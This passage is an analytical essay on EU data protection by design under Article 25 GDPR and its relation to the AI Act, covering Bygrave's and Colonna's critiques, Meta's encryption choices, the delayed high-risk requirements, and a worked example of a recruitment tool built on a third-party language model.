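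Bygrave's prediction holds for Instagram, but not as a general rule about what powerful firms will do. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, encrypts messages end to end by default, and Meta made this the default on Messenger in late 2023. In 2017 Bygrave tentatively cited Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp as a sign of the forces working against privacy technology, but WhatsApp has kept its encryption, which Davis notes is a central feature of the product. A large company can evidently deploy strong privacy technology when that suits its business.

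Davis argues that Article 25 required Meta to encrypt Instagram messages by default. Meta can hardly deny that the technology is state of the art, since it uses encryption elsewhere, and a protective setting that users must switch on does not satisfy a duty to protect data by default. The argument again resembles the test of a reasonable alternative design, and here the alternative is one the company already uses.

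The argument is strong on feasibility but less conclusive on purpose. Article 25(2) limits processing to what is necessary for each specific purpose, and Meta could argue that detecting abuse on Instagram requires access to messages. Instagram also helps strangers find each other, so the risks may differ from those on WhatsApp. Meta would still have to explain why it needs access to every conversation on Instagram but not on Messenger. Davis also relies on *Podchasov v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights rejected laws that require a general weakening of encryption. That judgment limits what a state may demand, but it does not by itself establish that a private company must offer encryption.

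Davis considers the case an unusually clear test for the authorities. If they accept the withdrawal without examining it, companies may reasonably conclude that they can drop a safeguard once it becomes inconvenient. If an authority successfully challenges the withdrawal, the article will have overcome such interests in one of its hardest settings, although Bygrave considered it too weak to do so.

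As a more systematic remedy, Rubinstein and Good propose requiring controllers to use PETs that are mature enough for practical deployment. This would address several of Bygrave's concerns, because engineers would know what to build, authorities would have a clearer standard to enforce, and suppliers could count on demand that no single hospital or shop could create. End-to-end encryption would be an obvious candidate for messaging services, since WhatsApp already uses it.

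Someone would have to decide when a technology is mature and where it fits, though, and authorities have hesitated to make such choices. Among the enforcement decisions that Michelakaki and Barros Vale studied, only one, from Norway, applied data protection requirements to PETs. The EDPB also warns that these technologies may not satisfy Article 25 by themselves. A workable rule could require a controller to use a mature technology unless the controller can show that it would prevent compliance with another legal duty or seriously harm the people concerned. Meta would then have to justify reading Instagram messages, and the company with the voice assistant could explain why it kept a way to find its customers' recordings.

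## Who designs a system, and what this means for AI rules

Even a clear and well-enforced design duty can fail if it falls on someone who did not design the system. Bygrave makes this criticism of Article 25, which binds controllers although other organisations often make the basic design decisions. His examples are the World Wide Web Consortium and the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose technical standards affect how many organisations process personal data, but which cannot plausibly count as controllers. For decades, for example, the internet's standard method of looking up web addresses sent requests unencrypted. Others on the network could see which sites a person was visiting, and a hospital could not prevent this by redesigning its own website.

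Timing adds to the problem, because a manufacturer may have finished the product before the controller's duty begins. With cloud platforms and connected cars, it can be hard to identify the controller.

The drafters apparently saw the gap, but Bygrave notes that their encouragement to producers comes near the end of recital 78, a long and dense part of the preamble. He questions whether such leniency is justified if data protection by design is part of the EU's constitutional law. Courts can narrow the gap by reading "controller" broadly, as the Court of Justice did with Google's search engine and later with Russmedia's marketplace. But both companies ran those services. A firm that sells software and never handles the data is much harder to fit into the definition.

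### Sharing the duty along the supply chain

Colonna (2022), in *Addressing the Responsibility Gap in Data Protection by Design*, illustrates the problem with an online exam. A Swedish university uses facial recognition to detect cheating. The software fails to recognise a dark-skinned student, even after she turns on the lights and shines a torch over her head, and locks her out. The developer may have used an open-source component with a history of racial bias, a supplier may have mislabelled images when adapting a model, or the camera may have been faulty. The university might be liable under Article 25 but may be unable to find the fault, let alone repair it. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands".

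Colonna wants everyone who builds part of a system, including firms that are not controllers, to share responsibility for preventing such harm. They would owe this duty to the people their products affect as well as to their customers. She looks mainly to contracts, product liability and cybersecurity law, and does not propose rewriting the whole GDPR. A contract could require the supplier to tell the university when technical progress makes a safeguard outdated, which the EDPB already recommends. The supplier could also disclose which techniques the system uses and what setting it was built for, so the university could judge whether it suits an exam.

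She rejects the simpler solution of treating more and more suppliers as joint controllers. A firm with only a slight connection to the processing could then have every duty the GDPR places on controllers. It might also have to compensate a victim in full and recover the money from the other controllers, with no settled method for dividing the amount between them. Her own proposal faces a similar difficulty, because she accepts that shared responsibility need not mean equal responsibility, so someone still has to decide what each firm should have done.

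Contracts also depend on bargaining power, which Bygrave thinks many controllers lack. Legislation that binds producers directly avoids this problem. In his later article on security by design, Bygrave welcomed proposals to extend security duties to manufacturers. The EU has since adopted one such law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which has yet to take full effect. It requires manufacturers to secure their connected products and to limit the data those products process to what their purpose requires.

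### What counts as design

In the same article, Bygrave examines what activity a design duty covers. Article 25(1) refers to measures "designed to" implement data protection principles. He thinks this requires the controller to work out a solution and engineer it, although the phrase could simply mean "intended to".

Bygrave relies on a definition by Paul Ralph and Yair Wand, who study information systems. They define a design as a specification of an object, which an agent produces to achieve goals in a particular environment. The agent uses a set of basic components and must satisfy requirements within certain constraints. For a hospital's records system, the goals would include confidentiality and fast treatment, and the environment might be a ward where staff share computers. One requirement could be that only the treating staff can open a file, and the constraints would include the budget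 and the need for emergency access. On Bygrave's reading, a hospital that sincerely wants privacy but never makes a workable plan for it has not met the duty.

Ralph and Wand regard design as an activity, not a phase that ends when programming begins. It can resume whenever someone, including a user, changes the system's structure. Bygrave therefore wants legislation to make clear that design duties cover maintenance, updates and how people use a system, as well as the initial plan.

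He also wants designers to talk to users regularly. He finds that the legislation gives this little recognition and treats users mainly as potential victims. Users often know things a designer needs to know. A nurse could explain, for example, that colleagues leave a shared computer logged in because logging in takes too long, so the access log records the wrong person.

### Agile development and unforeseen uses

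Under the traditional "waterfall" method, a software team settles the requirements first, then designs, programs and tests the system. A privacy review fits naturally before programming starts. Agile teams instead release a basic product early and revise it in short cycles, often combining modules that different people designed. Bygrave thinks this makes it harder to steer development towards a planned result. One team might add location data to a delivery app while another adds a customer history, and the two features together would create a record of people's movements that neither team had planned.

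Bygrave thinks teams using agile methods can still meet design duties, because they can deal with security in each cycle. But he sees clear benefits in the waterfall method, which forces a team to clarify its goals early. He cites the security engineer Ross Anderson, who observed that Microsoft, the largest firm promoting evolutionary development, went back to a waterfall approach for security.

Article 25 probably suits agile development better than the word "design" suggests, since the duty continues for as long as the processing does. Controllers must also show how they complied, which may be harder than complying because agile teams tend to produce less documentation.

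Responsibility is harder to assign for unforeseen uses. Colonna points out that facial recognition software developed to monitor patients' health can also be used for surveillance. The producer can fairly object that it could not build safeguards against a use it never imagined. The controller, the organisation that adopts the new use, knows its purpose but may be unable to change the product. This suggests that the law should bind both, making the producer responsible for foreseeable uses and the controller for the use it chooses.

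### Security as a pretext

A company can also invoke a design duty to serve its own interests. In 2010 Sony issued an update for its PlayStation 3 console that removed OtherOS, a feature that let owners install the Linux operating system. Sony cited security and piracy. Many owners thought the company was protecting its commercial interests, and some sued. Bygrave gives a similar example of printer manufacturers that cite the danger of hacking when they make their printers reject other companies' ink cartridges. He calls this "security-washing" and warns that it could undermine public support for security by design. He has the same concern about governments that use security to justify authoritarian measures.

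Companies could misuse data protection by design in the same way, although Bygrave's examples concern security. A phone maker might cite privacy as a reason to deny competitors' apps access to data that its own apps still use. Article 25 offers some protection against this, because a controller must be able to show that its measures implement data protection principles effectively. A regulator could ask why the restriction does not apply to the company's own apps.

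### Generic rules and vague rules

Bygrave concedes that any legal requirement for security by design has to be fairly generic. A detailed list of techniques would soon be out of date and could not suit every system. This seems to conflict with his complaint that Article 25 is vague.

The concession only partly weakens the complaint. Bygrave wants generic rules that focus on function, and a rule can define a function clearly without prescribing a technology. For example, the rule "The system must record who opens each file" would apply to any database, and an engineer would know what to build. Article 25(1) instead refers to principles, some as broad as fairness. Bygrave's objections to the article's legal language and missing cross-references also still hold, because neither the legal language nor the lack of cross-references makes the rule more adaptable.

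California's 2018 law on connected devices combines both approaches. It requires manufacturers to provide "reasonable" security features and includes a specific rule aimed at ending generic passwords. The password rule evidently did not make up for the uncertainty of the general requirement. Bygrave reports that the law caused confusion and panic, particularly because authoritative guidance was lacking.

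### The AI Act as a law on design

In his article on security by design, Bygrave counts the proposed AI Act among the laws that require it. The proposal called for high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. He says its other provisions in effect require "logging by design", "transparency by design" and "human oversight by design".

He later turned to the systems that largely escape these requirements. According to its abstract, the University of Oslo seminar *Regulation of "low-risk" AI systems under the forthcoming AI Act* (2024) was to examine critically the role of codes of conduct for lower-risk AI. The seminar's title also included the question "a case of no sticks, no carrots?" Article 95 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER X*, requires the authorities to encourage codes through which firms voluntarily apply some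 or all of the high-risk requirements to other AI systems. Recital 78 of the GDPR encourages producers in a similar way, and Article 95 probably has the same weakness.

The wider comparison between Article 25 and the final AI Act is an inference from the two laws, not Bygrave's analysis. Articles 8 to 15 of the Act set the main requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements fall on the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system in its work and has separate, lighter duties.

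| | Article 25 of the GDPR | Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Controllers | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| When | From the choice of means until processing ends | Before the system reaches the market or enters service, and throughout its life |
| What they must do | Take appropriate measures to implement data protection principles | Manage risks, govern data, keep documentation and logs, give instructions, enable human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
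| Who supplies the detail | Controllers, with guidance from authorities and courts | Mainly European standards bodies and the European Commission |

The AI Act goes a long way towards meeting Bygrave's criticism about producers, since it binds the company that builds the system even if that company never handles a customer's data. It also names functions that a high-risk system must have, such as automatic event recording and a way for the people overseeing it to override its output or stop it. Some vagueness remains, but much of it now concerns how well a function must work. The provider knows it needs a log and human oversight, but must still decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and which remaining risks are acceptable.

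Technical standards are supposed to help with those decisions. If a provider follows a European standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This should suit engineers, who are more used to specifications than to legislation. It also gives standards bodies a formal role, whereas Article 25 hardly applies to them. The danger is that technical committees, in which industry has strong influence, will settle political questions about fairness and acceptable risk.

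The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and the Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products that have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

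FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, says the delay is meant to ensure that standards, guidelines and national authorities are in place before enforcement begins. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The delay supports Bygrave's view that a general duty needs detailed guidance from elsewhere, but relying on that guidance also means people will wait longer for the protection. Article 25, by contrast, took effect without waiting for such guidance.

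### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

Suppose an employer builds a tool that ranks job applications, using a language model that another company trained. Recruitment is one of the AI Act's high-risk fields. The employer puts the tool into service under its own name, so it is both the provider and the deployer. It is also the controller of the applicants' data. Applying both laws to this case is again an inference from their wording.

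Article 25 clearly covers the choices about applicants' data. The employer has to decide which parts of an application the model needs, and it should probably remove photographs and birth dates before passing applications to the model. By default, it must limit how long it keeps the rankings and which staff can see them. If the model company processes the applications on the employer's behalf, the employer must also check that the company offers sufficient guarantees, for example about deleting the data.

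The AI Act covers other parts of the design. Once the high-risk rules apply, the employer will have to build in logging, test the tool's accuracy and make sure a recruiter can disregard a ranking. It will also have to look for bias, which may conflict with data minimisation. To check whether the tool ranks ethnic minorities lower, the employer may need data on ethnicity it would otherwise have no reason to collect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI extends the legal basis for some of this processing.

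The choices the model company made during training are the hardest for the law to reach. If its training data included personal data, the company was probably a controller for that processing and had its own duties under Article 25, but those duties do not make it responsible for how the employer ranks applicants. Under the AI Act, the company must document its model and give firms that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The employer and the company must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the employer needs, much as Colonna proposed.

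This still leaves a smaller version of the gap that Bygrave identified. If the employer discovers that the model favours applicants who write like native speakers, it can change its instructions to the model, add checks or choose another model, but it usually can't retrain the one it has. The AI Act gives the employer a right to information about the model and places further duties on the makers of the most capable models, but the employer remains responsible for how the tool performs in recruitment.

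A rejected applicant also has more rights against the employer than against the model company. Colonna criticised the 2021 proposal for giving people no way to complain or seek redress. The final Act lets them complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision. But the deployer, here the employer, has to give that explanation, so the Act only partly creates the direct relationship between technology companies and affected people that she wanted.

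If the employer used the same model only to answer staff questions about holiday leave, the tool would normally not be high-risk. Articles 8 to 15 would not apply, and the employer could ignore any voluntary code. Article 25 would still apply to the personal data in the questions and answers.

### The case for flexible duties

As the holiday assistant illustrates, the main advantage of a duty based on principles is that it applies to a system without anyone having to list it. The EU adopted Article 25 in 2016, before today's language models existed, and it covers them without amendment. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on systems with particular purposes, and legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They then amended the Act before its high-risk requirements applied.

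Flexible duties also suit small organisations. A sports club and a bank can both comply with Article 25 by taking measures proportionate to their risks, whereas a uniform list of functions might require too much of the club and too little of the bank. Detailed rules can also encourage a company to do what is listed and nothing more.

The drawback of flexibility is that the company with an interest in collecting more data makes the first judgment about what is appropriate. Flexibility is therefore easiest to defend where circumstances differ, as with the acceptable error rate of a ranking tool, and harder to defend for a basic function such as an access log, which almost any system holding sensitive records needs. The law could combine a short list of required functions with a general duty, such as Article 25, that covers whatever the list misses.

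The EU is also revising the GDPR through a separate Digital Omnibus. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that in October 2026 the Council agreed to keep the current definition of personal data, set out standards for pseudonymisation and streamline the rules on AI training. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. Clearer standards for pseudonymisation would help controllers apply Article 25, but not if they have bought a product they cannot redesign.
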